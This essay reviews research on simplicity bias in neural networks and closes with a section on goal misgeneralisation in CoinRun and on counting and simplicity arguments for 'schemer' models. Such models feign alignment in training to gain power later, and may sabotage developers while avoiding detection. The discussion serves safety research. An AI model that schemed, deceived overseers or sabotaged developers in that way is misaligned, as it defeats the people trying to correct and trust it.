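Convolution assumes locality and shift symmetry, and neither makes sense for a table in which one column is an airline and the next is a departure time. Goldblum and colleagues took tables from fields such as ad clicks and flight delays and turned each row into a small image, with one feature per pixel and zeros in any spare pixels. They balanced the classes so that always guessing the most common one would not help, then trained a small convolutional network on the images.

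The network predicted well despite the mismatch. When the researchers compressed it using Lotfi and colleagues' method, the resulting error bounds were close to the actual test errors. They conclude that a preference for low complexity accounts for almost all of the network's success on these tables. The bounds show that training found compressible networks that fit the labels. But the researchers didn't compare these networks with methods designed for tables, so the experiment can't show that the image network's bias was particularly good.

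A second experiment combined two image networks, GoogLeNet and ViT. GoogLeNet is a small convolutional network that does well on small datasets, and ViT is a large Transformer that does better on ImageNet. The combined learner takes a weighted average of their outputs and penalizes the weight on ViT, so it relies on GoogLeNet unless ViT fits the data better.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
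|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two datasets and lost three points on the third. With a different large Transformer, it lost nothing on CIFAR-100. So a single learner can handle both small and large datasets. But this is weak evidence for short descriptions in particular, because the researchers chose which network to favour and already knew where each did well.

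### Language models and simple sequences

To test GPT-3's preference for simpler sequences, the same researchers defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that generates it. Formulas could use the number 2, the position i, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They listed all the small formulas and cut every sequence to 30 digits, because a model gives longer sequences lower probability whatever their pattern.

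The untrained models matter because GPT-3 could have learned its preference from its training text. The researchers gave GPT-2 random weights a million times and had it generate ten binary symbols each time. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has a complexity of 1 and 0101010101 a complexity of 2. Simple sequences came up exponentially more often than complex ones. Untrained models could also predict the next symbol of a simple sequence better than chance.

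The effect looks much smaller in sequences of 100 symbols, of which the researchers generated 100,000 from each source.

| Source | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Random symbols | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | about 98.0 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

With so many samples, chance can't explain the gap between the first two rows. But the gap would be just as large if only one untrained model in 270 repeated a single symbol and the rest produced random sequences. By this measure, nearly all of a trained language model's preference for repetition comes from its training data.

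Goldblum and colleagues call several of their experiments proofs of concept and acknowledge that they can't be sure the pattern holds for all datasets and models. They also note that a Transformer spends a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents it from implementing many short algorithms that would generalise well.

### The activation function

Each unit in a network passes the weighted sum of its inputs through an activation function. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that the preference for simple functions depends heavily on the choice of activation function. They gave small networks random weights and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by their frequencies, by the degree of the polynomials needed to approximate them, and by how well their outputs compress. The three measures agreed closely.

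ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, the functions became much more complex as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. This helps explain why Mingard and colleagues could weaken tanh networks' preference for simple functions by enlarging their starting weights. Residual connections kept complexity low for every activation, while multiplying internal values together, as attention does, raised it.

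The choice of activation function also affects untrained language models. When Teney and colleagues replaced the activation in an untrained GPT-2, its sequences became less complex with ReLU and more complex with tanh or sine. The preference for simple sequences that Goldblum and colleagues found in untrained models is therefore partly a result of design choices, which designers probably settled on because they worked on the data people cared about.

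To test whether the preference can do harm, the 2024 study used a task with an adjustable frequency. Each input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on whether their sum leaves a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M. With a smaller M, the label flips more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks generalised when M was 10. When M was 7 or 4, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after the researchers tuned a factor that scales the input to each activation. The best factor was larger for smaller M.

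Other activation functions failed at every setting, so matching the target's complexity was not enough. The researchers also built a network with no preference for any frequency. With random weights, it computed functions that look like white noise. It could be trained, but they found it practically useless.

### Learning the activation

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a computer to search for better activation functions. They described each function by its height at about 50 points joined by straight lines, which allows smooth curves, waves and sudden jumps. An inner loop trained a network with the function held fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the function to improve predictions on held-out data. Each round began with new random weights and a new split of the data.

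For classifying images, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth version very close to GeLU, an activation already in wide use. When the researchers used the same images but asked the network to output the class as a quantity, such as the number 7 for a picture of a seven, the learned activation functions did clearly better than ReLU. The networks that used them also computed more complex functions. Complexity here means total variation, which is how much the output rises and falls in total along a line between two training examples. An output that climbs once from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, and one that switches between 0 and 1 ten times has a total variation of 10.

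The best bias depends on the form of the answer as well as the images. Image classification may also be too broad a category to have a single best bias. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) allows the role of simplicity bias to differ between types of image task.

Across 16 real tabular datasets, plain ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees, and those with learned functions applied separately to each input column sometimes beat them by producing sharp jumps at particular values of a column, as a tree does. Such jumps suit tables, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Some datasets still favoured simple functions, and the level of complexity that gave the best accuracy varied between them. A network can therefore beat guessing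 on a table, as Goldblum and colleagues' image network did, even when its bias is far from the best available.

Learned activations also nearly removed the delay in grokking. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation converged about ten times faster than ReLU networks. Teney and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from a mismatch between the task and the architecture's bias, but they can't yet explain why some of their networks began to overfit with longer training.

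### Transformers built for one task

The networks in that study were small and simple. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, extended the method to Transformers in July 2026. A Transformer's main non-linear parts are the GeLU in its ordinary layers and the softmax in attention, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. The researchers replaced one or both with learned functions and worked in two stages:

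1. They trained several models in parallel on one task. The models had separate weights but shared the learned functions, which the researchers adjusted using held-out data.
2. They froze the functions, discarded the weights and trained new models from scratch, either on the same task or on a different one.

The second stage tested whether a bias that suits one task also suits another. Eight of the tasks were algorithmic, such as adding four-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance, copying a sequence and finding an item in a list. The hardest was nested arithmetic modulo 7, with problems like (2 − (6 − 1)) × 3.

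The new Transformers did much better than standard ones on the task they were designed for. They converged two to three times faster on addition and nested arithmetic, and their results varied less between random starts. On nested arithmetic, the standard model fitted its training data but made errors on the test set, a problem the new design solved. Most of the gain came from replacing GeLU.

Few of these gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks. The clearest transfer was between addition and addition with the digits reversed, which are nearly the same task. Many designs did worse than a standard Transformer on other tasks.

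The results were different for language and code. On a dataset of children's stories, a two-layer model with a learned activation function predicted 64.3% of tokens correctly, against 63.7% with GeLU. Gains were somewhat larger on code than on English, and designs learned on one dataset worked about as well on the others. The researchers also learned a function on a two-layer model of web text and reused it in deeper models. In one with 12 layers and 162 million parameters, it lowered the loss from 3.72 to 3.68. Replacing softmax had little or no benefit.

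Standard Transformers are therefore close to a good design for text, though a similar design would be better, and they are far from a good design for arithmetic. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that the differences may disappear with more data.

### What each side can infer

Some of the disagreement is about what "serves" means. Goldblum and colleagues argue that one learner can do well on a wide range of problems, which can be true even if a specialized learner does better at addition. Teney and colleagues agree that the usual preference for simplicity works well on average. Their experiments refute the stronger claim that lower complexity, by a measure such as total variation, leads to better predictions on every task.

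A defender of short descriptions can respond by changing how complexity is measured. The activation functions learned for modular addition look like sine waves, and the network that learned addition modulo 113 represented numbers as angles on circles. A periodic function that is complex when built from ReLUs may need only a few sine-shaped parts. On this view, the learned activation gives the network a language in which the right answer is short, rather than making it prefer complexity. This description is fair, but it brings back the problem of language dependence, because the researchers found the suitable language by training on the task.

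The defender can add that such a language takes few bits to specify. For web text, a polynomial with 19 coefficients worked about as well as the original learned function, and at 32 bits per coefficient it takes about 600 bits. A general learner could store many such components and use held-out data to choose between them, just as it could choose between 100 million models. But its bias would then differ from task to task, and only its method of choosing would stay the same.

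The results also don't show that the tasks are incompatible. Teney and colleagues optimised each Transformer for one narrow task, so some loss of generality was likely, and they leave open whether a design optimised for several tasks would avoid it. Their 2025 study of simpler networks on 22 algorithmic tasks is encouraging. ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy, activations learned for a single task averaged 54.0%, and one activation learned on all 22 tasks together reached 61.5%. However, those tasks were all operations on two numbers, so they had more in common than addition has with matching brackets.

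### Penalising complexity directly

Another way to test a general preference for simplicity is to fix one measure, add it to the training objective and see where it helps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, did this with a measure they call effective degree. They take two training examples, blend one gradually into the other, and record how the network's output changes along the way. They then fit this curve with a weighted sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family $T_0, T_1, T_2, \dots$ of increasing degree. If $c_k$ is the weight on $T_k$, the effective degree is

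$$\text{ED} = \sum_k |c_k|\,k$$

averaged over many pairs of examples. Three simple curves show how it behaves.

| Output along the path | Fitted sum | Effective degree |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | $\tfrac12 T_0 + \tfrac12 T_1$ | 0.5 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 | $\tfrac12 T_0 - \tfrac12 T_2$ | 1 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 and returns to 1, twice | $\tfrac12 T_0 + \tfrac12 T_4$ | 2 |

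Across 27 training set-ups for an image network on CIFAR-10, effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy, while the weight norm had a negative correlation with the gap. The 0.94 is somewhat inflated because the researchers report the best result from several versions of their measure, though they did the same for some rival measures.

In a grokking experiment on division modulo 97 with weight decay switched off, effective degree rose while the network memorised, peaked near the point where its predictions on new cases began to improve, and then fell. The weight norm rose throughout, so the network moved to a general solution without its weights shrinking.

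Penalizing effective degree raised the accuracy of a small vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%. On ImageNet, it raised a larger model's accuracy from 71.4% to 72.8%, or from 74.4% to 75.0% with a stronger training recipe. It also improved results on unseen levels of four video games and on three text tasks, though some of the text gains were within the variation between runs. The penalty roughly doubles training time.

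This is good evidence that one explicit measure can help in several fields, but the measure uses information about each task. When the researchers drew paths between images of random pixels instead of real images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.3%, and the gain disappeared. The network's function has to be simple near real data, so the data determine where it has to be simple. The main CIFAR-10 result also used the correct labels at the two ends of each path, and accuracy without them was 90.0%.

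Zhang, Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty separately for different kinds of task. They did not try it on the tabular data or image regression where Teney's group found that more complex functions did better. In the video games, they applied it only to the network that chooses actions and not to the one that estimates future reward, reasoning that the estimate may need to change suddenly, for example at the edge of a cliff.

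## Simple features and behaviour outside the training data

A rule with low test error can still fail on inputs unlike the training data if it relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label only in data similar to the training data. Many shortcuts are simple, so a preference for simple rules can hurt a network on unfamiliar data even if it helps on familiar data.

### Shortcuts

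In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. The network learned to use location. It classified new images with the same layout correctly, but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear elsewhere. The design of a convolutional network would have prevented this shortcut.

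Real datasets contain similar shortcuts. Some networks failed to recognise cows on beaches because most cows in their training photographs stood on grass. A pneumonia classifier learned to identify which hospital took each X-ray, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues point out that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts, because they contain the same regularities.

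Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they controlled how simple each feature was. They measured a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A linear feature needs one cut to separate the two classes. In a "7-slab" feature, the classes alternate in seven bands, so separating them takes six cuts.

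One dataset had 50 features. The first was linear but noisy. It gave no information about one example in ten, so a network using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 was a 7-slab feature that predicted the label perfectly. The researchers trained small networks on 40,000 examples, after searching for the best training settings.

| Training and test data | Test accuracy |
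|---|---|
| Only the 7-slab features | 100% |
| All 50 features | 94–95% |
| All 50 features, with the linear one shuffled between test examples | 50% |

The networks could learn the perfect features, but ignored all 49 of them when the noisy linear one was present. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had presumably memorised most of the examples whose labels the linear feature didn't determine. In this case the preference for simplicity hurt accuracy even on data like the training data.

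The same thing happened with images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Combining the predictions of several networks didn't solve the problem on these datasets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a "feature".

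### The switching point between two rules

Marty and colleagues explain when a network will use a shortcut with the two-part code of minimum description length. Describing a rule takes L bits. Encoding the labels with it then takes d more bits per example than the best possible predictor would need. With N examples, the total is L + Nd. A typical shortcut has a small L and a large d, while a robust rule, which also works on unfamiliar data, often has a larger L and a smaller d. The totals are equal when $L_{short} + N d_{short} = L_{robust} + N d_{robust}$, which gives

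$$N^* = \frac{L_{robust} - L_{short}}{d_{short} - d_{robust}}$$

The number of examples at which the more complex rule starts to give the shorter total is the number of extra bits needed to describe it divided by the number of bits it saves per example. Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits and has an excess of 0.30 bits per example, while a robust rule takes 2,000 bits and has an excess of 0.05. The shortcut gives the shorter total up to 1,950/0.25 = 7,800 examples, after which the robust rule does.

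A more reliable shortcut delays the switch. If its excess were 0.10 bits, the robust rule would save only 0.05 bits per example and the switch would come at 39,000 examples. If the shortcut predicted the training labels as well as the robust rule did, the switch would never come. This is the case with the stars and moons, where more varied images would have helped by making location a worse predictor, but more images with the same layout would not.

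The most predictive rule isn't always robust either. A classifier could identify which hospital took a scan and adjust for that hospital's habits, but this would help only on scans from hospitals in its training data. Suppose this rule takes 10,000 bits and has an excess of 0.01.

| Examples | Shortcut, total bits | Robust rule, total bits | Hospital-specific rule, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | 2,050 | 10,010 |
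| 7,800 | 2,390 | 2,390 | 10,078 |
| 50,000 | 15,050 | 4,500 | 10,500 |
| 200,000 | 60,050 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,050 | 52,000 | 20,000 |

The robust rule has the shortest total only between 7,800 and 200,000 examples. Beyond that range, more data makes the learner less robust.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested this account on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into those below 5 and those of 5 or more. The images came from two artificial "environments" and contained three clues:

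- The shape of the digit, which is the robust feature.
- Its colour, red or green. In one environment red meant 5 or more, and in the other it meant below 5.
- A watermark of 32 pixels down the right-hand edge. Each environment had its own set of watermarks, so a network that memorised them could tell which environment an image came from and then read the label off the colour.

In the first experiment, three quarters of the images came from one environment and there were no informative watermarks. Colour alone therefore predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, leaving about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while shape always predicted it correctly. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

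The second experiment produced the opposite effect. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape alone could predict only 85% of them. Colour and watermark together still predicted every label, but using them required memorising 100 watermarks. Networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which would not help in a new environment.

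The researchers then varied the noise and the number of watermarks, and calculated N\* for each version. They compared it with the dataset size at which trained networks switched features. To find that size, they shuffled one feature at a time and checked which shuffle reduced accuracy more. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. As the formula implies, noisier colours made networks switch to shape earlier, and more watermarks made them abandon shape later.

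The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, so it predicts sudden switches. Real networks switched gradually and used a mixture of features near the switching point. Most real tasks have many partly informative features that interact, and Marty and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

### Description length as speed of learning

To calculate N\*, the researchers had to estimate L, the length of a rule such as "recognise the digit", which they did with a method called prequential coding. A network trains on the first few examples, predicts the labels of the next batch, trains again on everything so far, and so on. L is the number of extra bits needed to encode the labels during this process, compared with using the fully trained network. For example, if a network needs 0.5 extra bits for each of the first 1,000 labels and none after that, L is 500.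 To measure the rule for one feature, the researchers shuffled all the other features. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a prequential code length depends on the learning algorithm and never encodes the model directly.

The explanation is therefore partly circular, because a rule counts as short if this kind of network learns it from few examples. Saying that networks choose short rules is close to saying that they choose what they learn quickly. The result is still informative, because the researchers measured each feature alone and then predicted what networks would do with several at once. The formula also gives how much accuracy makes up for slower learning, and it could have been wrong.

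Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset shows how much the theory's prediction depends on how complexity is measured. The linear feature predicts one label in ten no better than a coin toss, so encoding the labels with it takes an extra 0.1 bits per example. A 7-slab feature needs six cuts instead of one, so describing it directly takes five more numbers, or 160 bits at 32 bits each. By that measure, networks should switch to the 7-slab feature at about 1,600 examples, yet they still used the linear feature at 40,000. The theory can accommodate this if the 7-slab rule is at least 4,000 bits more complex than the linear one when complexity is measured by speed of learning. That is possible, but the extra complexity would then come mainly from how gradient descent learns and could not be calculated from a short description of the feature.

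### What a short rule guarantees

Short rules have a guarantee on familiar data whether or not they are shortcuts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a version of the earlier error bound for rules that fit every training example. A rule with a true error of p fits n independent examples with probability at most $e^{-np}$. Using this in place of Hoeffding's inequality gives, for a rule of K bits,

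$$\text{error} \le \frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, a 2,000-bit rule that fits them all has an error of at most 1.4%. A 50-bit shortcut that fits them all has an error of at most 0.04%. The shortcut has the better guarantee, and on data from the same source it deserves it. But the guarantee doesn't cover inputs from anywhere else.

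A learner that picks the shortest rule fitting its training data will be right on unfamiliar inputs only if the data rule out every rule that is shorter than the correct one and goes wrong on those inputs. Yang and colleagues give an example where the data fail to do this. The task is to accept strings made of one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Of the 31 strings of up to four symbols, including the empty one, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings fits all 31 and may be shorter than a rule that compares the two counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

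Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, work out how long the training strings need to be. They start with finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and remember only which of c states they are in. If two such machines compute different functions, they disagree on some string of at most 2c − 2 symbols. So if the true rule needs c states and the training data include every string up to that length, the smallest automaton that fits will be right on strings of any length. For five states, that means training on all 511 binary strings of up to eight symbols.

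No finite automaton can check whether a string has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, because that requires unlimited counting. A context-free grammar, which can nest one pattern inside another, can describe these strings. For such grammars, some training length is always enough, but no program can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the grammar. Such a program would let us decide whether two grammars are equivalent by comparing them on all strings up to that length, and that problem is undecidable. So even a learner with unlimited computing power that always finds the simplest rule can't generally determine whether its training strings are long enough.

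### Hiding the shortcut

Another approach is to restrict what the rule can use. Yang and colleagues trained Transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), using arithmetic modulo 10. A chain-of-thought model writes every step in one long sequence and can read all of it. A recursive model starts a fresh context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought model can imitate a recursive one, and that its description is longer by at most a constant factor plus a fixed number of bits. The two therefore have similar guarantees on familiar data.

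If the recursive model solves a subproblem correctly in training, it will also solve it inside any new expression, because its input is the same text. A chain-of-thought model lacks this guarantee because it may rely on text elsewhere in the sequence. The researchers prove that it must do so if its rule is shorter than every rule that fits the training data by reading only the subproblem. Otherwise, its rule would also work on the subproblem alone, and would be shorter than the shortest rule that does, which is impossible.

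The table shows how often each model got the final answer right on sequences of different lengths.

| Length, relative to the longest training sequences | Chain of thought | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

To see what the chain-of-thought models had learned, the researchers planted cues that matched the answer only during training. One cue was whether the answer came at an odd or even position in the sequence. When the researchers broke the link between cue and answer, the chain-of-thought models followed the cue in 70% to 99% of cases across six versions of the test. Their accuracy fell below 15%, while the recursive models stayed above 85%.

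This is strong evidence that hiding irrelevant information helps, but the researchers knew what was irrelevant and supplied training data already divided into subproblems. The guarantee doesn't cover new subproblems, and the recursive model's accuracy fell on the longest sequences, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. The results also count against Wilson's view that ruling hypotheses out is unnecessary. A heavy penalty on reading outside the subproblem might work as well as a ban, but someone would have to add that penalty, because a general preference for short rules can favour the shortcut.

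### Pretraining changes which rules are cheap

A rule takes fewer extra bits to describe when it reuses what a network learned in pretraining, as in Lotfi and colleagues' bounds. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is one reason pretraining helps. If pretraining shortened the description of the robust rule in the worked example from 2,000 bits to 150, the learner would switch away from the shortcut at 400 examples instead of 7,800.

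*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity for a given model as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen level of performance. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the task's complexity. If the program fine-tunes the model, its length includes the script and the fine-tuning data.

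Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested how pretraining affects whether a model learns a grammatical rule or a superficial one when both fit the training data equally well. They pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes. The grammatical rule was, for example, whether the main verb was in the "-ing" form, and the superficial rule was, for example, whether the sentence contained "the". Both rules gave the correct class for the training sentences, but only the grammatical rule did so for the test sentences.

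Neither rule encodes such training data in fewer bits than the other, so a two-part code would choose the shorter rule. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words followed the grammatical rule with any regularity, and even it often followed the superficial one. The researchers then replaced a few of the roughly 10,000 training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on a billion words needed 10 to 30 of these sentences to switch, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed 30 to 100. For models pretrained on a million words, even 100 weren't enough. These numbers roughly measure how many more bits each model needs to encode the grammatical rule than the superficial one.

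The extra model bits needed to use a feature depend on more than whether the model can detect it. Most models with little pretraining learned the grammatical rules well when the training sentences were unambiguous, but still preferred superficial rules when both kinds fitted the data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes a related finding by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict a feature's influence from how easily it could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it. These two quantities correspond roughly to the extra model bits and the bits saved per example in the formula for N\*.

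Pretraining doesn't always make the features it used cheaper. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse a linear network that builds each feature's coefficient from products of two weights. Among the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data exactly, training finds the one with the lowest penalty. For some starting weights, this penalty is

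$$\sum_i \frac{b_i^2}{|a_i|}$$

where $a_i$ is a feature's coefficient after pretraining and $b_i$ is its coefficient after fine-tuning. A feature with a pretraining coefficient of 10 then costs a tenth as much to use as one with a coefficient of 1. If the starting weights are very large, the penalty becomes an ordinary sum of squares and pretraining has no effect on it. The scale of the starting weights also mattered in an image network that the researchers pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two.

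Pretraining can also shorten rules that aren't robust. Suppose it shortened the hospital-specific rule from 10,000 bits to 2,150 and the robust rule to 150. The robust rule would then have the shortest total length between 400 and 50,000 examples, instead of between 7,800 and 200,000. The learner would find the robust rule with less data, but would also abandon it sooner for the hospital-specific rule.

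## Arguments from simplicity to the goals a model acquires

Training data can fail to determine which goal a network learns to pursue, just as they can fail to determine which feature a classifier uses. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills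 in the new levels but pursued an unintended goal.

A simple success rate can hide the problem. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues think "go right" was easier to learn, but they didn't measure the complexity of either goal. Their agent's actor and critic also learned different substitutes for the coin from the same training, which would be hard to explain with a single ranking of goals by simplicity. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials.

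More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could find coins anywhere in the level.

### Counting the goals that fit

Varied training may not help if a model behaves well in training for strategic reasons. A "schemer" is a model that does so in order to gain power later, usually for the sake of some other goal. Its behaviour in training could be identical to that of an aligned model, one that has the goal its designers intended. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, therefore treats the choice between them as a matter of inductive bias. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the counting argument for expecting schemers:

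1. To do well in training without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, such as the intended one, something closely correlated with it, or reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, from paperclips to happiness, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve it.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training.
4. Other things being equal, training should select a schemer.

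Carlsmith doubts the last step. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that ratio is weak evidence of where he ate if he may prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy" version of the argument, in which the many routes to scheming make it a possibility worth taking seriously. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and has had standard training.

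Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so almost every function that fits the training set gives wrong answers nearly everywhere else. Yet the trained network did generalise, even though networks can also represent the functions that don't. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on other data, and found these networks close to the ones that ordinary training reaches.

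Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is to treat every option as equally likely without knowing how the selection works. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. A commenter objected that human-friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of counting. The post's author replied that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it no legs, but evolution produces legs easily.

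The best rejoinder to Belrose and Pope is Hubinger's argument, in the comments on their essay, for counting programs or weight settings rather than functions. A simple function can be produced by many more of these than a complex one, so counting them predicts that networks generalise. Steven Byrnes added that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are then the same, because a short specification leaves more bits free to vary.

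Suppose a model stores its goal in 20 bits. One setting gives the intended goal, and half of all settings give some goal that would lead to scheming. Schemers then outnumber aligned models by 524,288 to 1. Equivalently, "some scheming goal" takes 1 bit to specify and the intended goal takes 20. But if scheming also needed 30 bits of machinery that an aligned model didn't need, aligned models would outnumber schemers by about 2,000 to 1. Byrnes expects any powerful AI to have that machinery already, since it must be able to plan and deceive. The main crux is whether scheming needs extra machinery, and counting goals can't resolve it.

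Another commenter cited CoinRun, where an agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins learned to go for the coin, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Byrnes replied that CoinRun agents are far too limited to scheme, and that every goal fits the training data only if the model can scheme. That is fair, but it also means that success in such games is little evidence about schemers either way.

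The corrected argument requires a measure of parameter volume in the "language" of a particular architecture. Researchers have estimated such volumes for functions of seven inputs by setting weights at random. To do the same for goals, they would need a test for whether a given network is a schemer. AISI says it knows of no previous work on a measurable indicator of concealed goals.

### Whether a schemer's goal is simpler

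In his simplicity argument, Hubinger divides a model into a world model, a procedure for pursuing goals, and a goal. Every model that performs well needs roughly the same world model and procedure, so only the goals differ in length. A complicated intended goal takes many bits to specify, while a schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available.

Here "simple" means that the code for the model's algorithm would be short. Carlsmith points out that the length depends on the programming language, and prefers to count the parameters a network uses. He also warns against calling a model simple merely because it has a high prior probability, since that makes the argument circular.

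By Carlsmith's estimates, a simpler goal could save a schemer very few parameters. Carlsmith assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so each concept takes at most a million parameters. But a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it, so it saves only on the "pointer" that makes a concept the model's goal. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, an average pointer needs no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

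Whether 50 bits is negligible depends on why simplicity matters. Carlsmith's preferred explanation is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other work, in which case 50 in a trillion hardly count. But if each extra bit halves a model's prior weight, 50 bits favour the schemer by about 10¹⁵ to 1, however large the model is. Hubinger describes the problem in absolute terms, as being some number of bits "underwater". Ten bits might be easy to overcome and 10,000 might require a fundamentally different way of training, and he says it is unclear which is closer to the truth.

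Carlsmith also notes that if training very strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, then training a model to collect gold coins should produce a schemer whose goal is to maximise hydrogen. He doubts this. One could reply that training makes the concepts involved in it simpler to specify, but that would also favour the intended goal.

A goal's simplicity here depends on how briefly it can be specified in the model's own concepts, and nobody knows how long those specifications are. Warstadt and colleagues probably came closest to measuring this when they tested how much evidence pretrained models needed before using a grammatical rule instead of a superficial one. Their study concerned rules for sorting sentences, not long-term goals.

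### What scheming costs

The speed argument favours aligned models because scheming takes extra computation. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking whether to stop cooperating. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. The argument depends on the computation used for each input, which program length does not measure.

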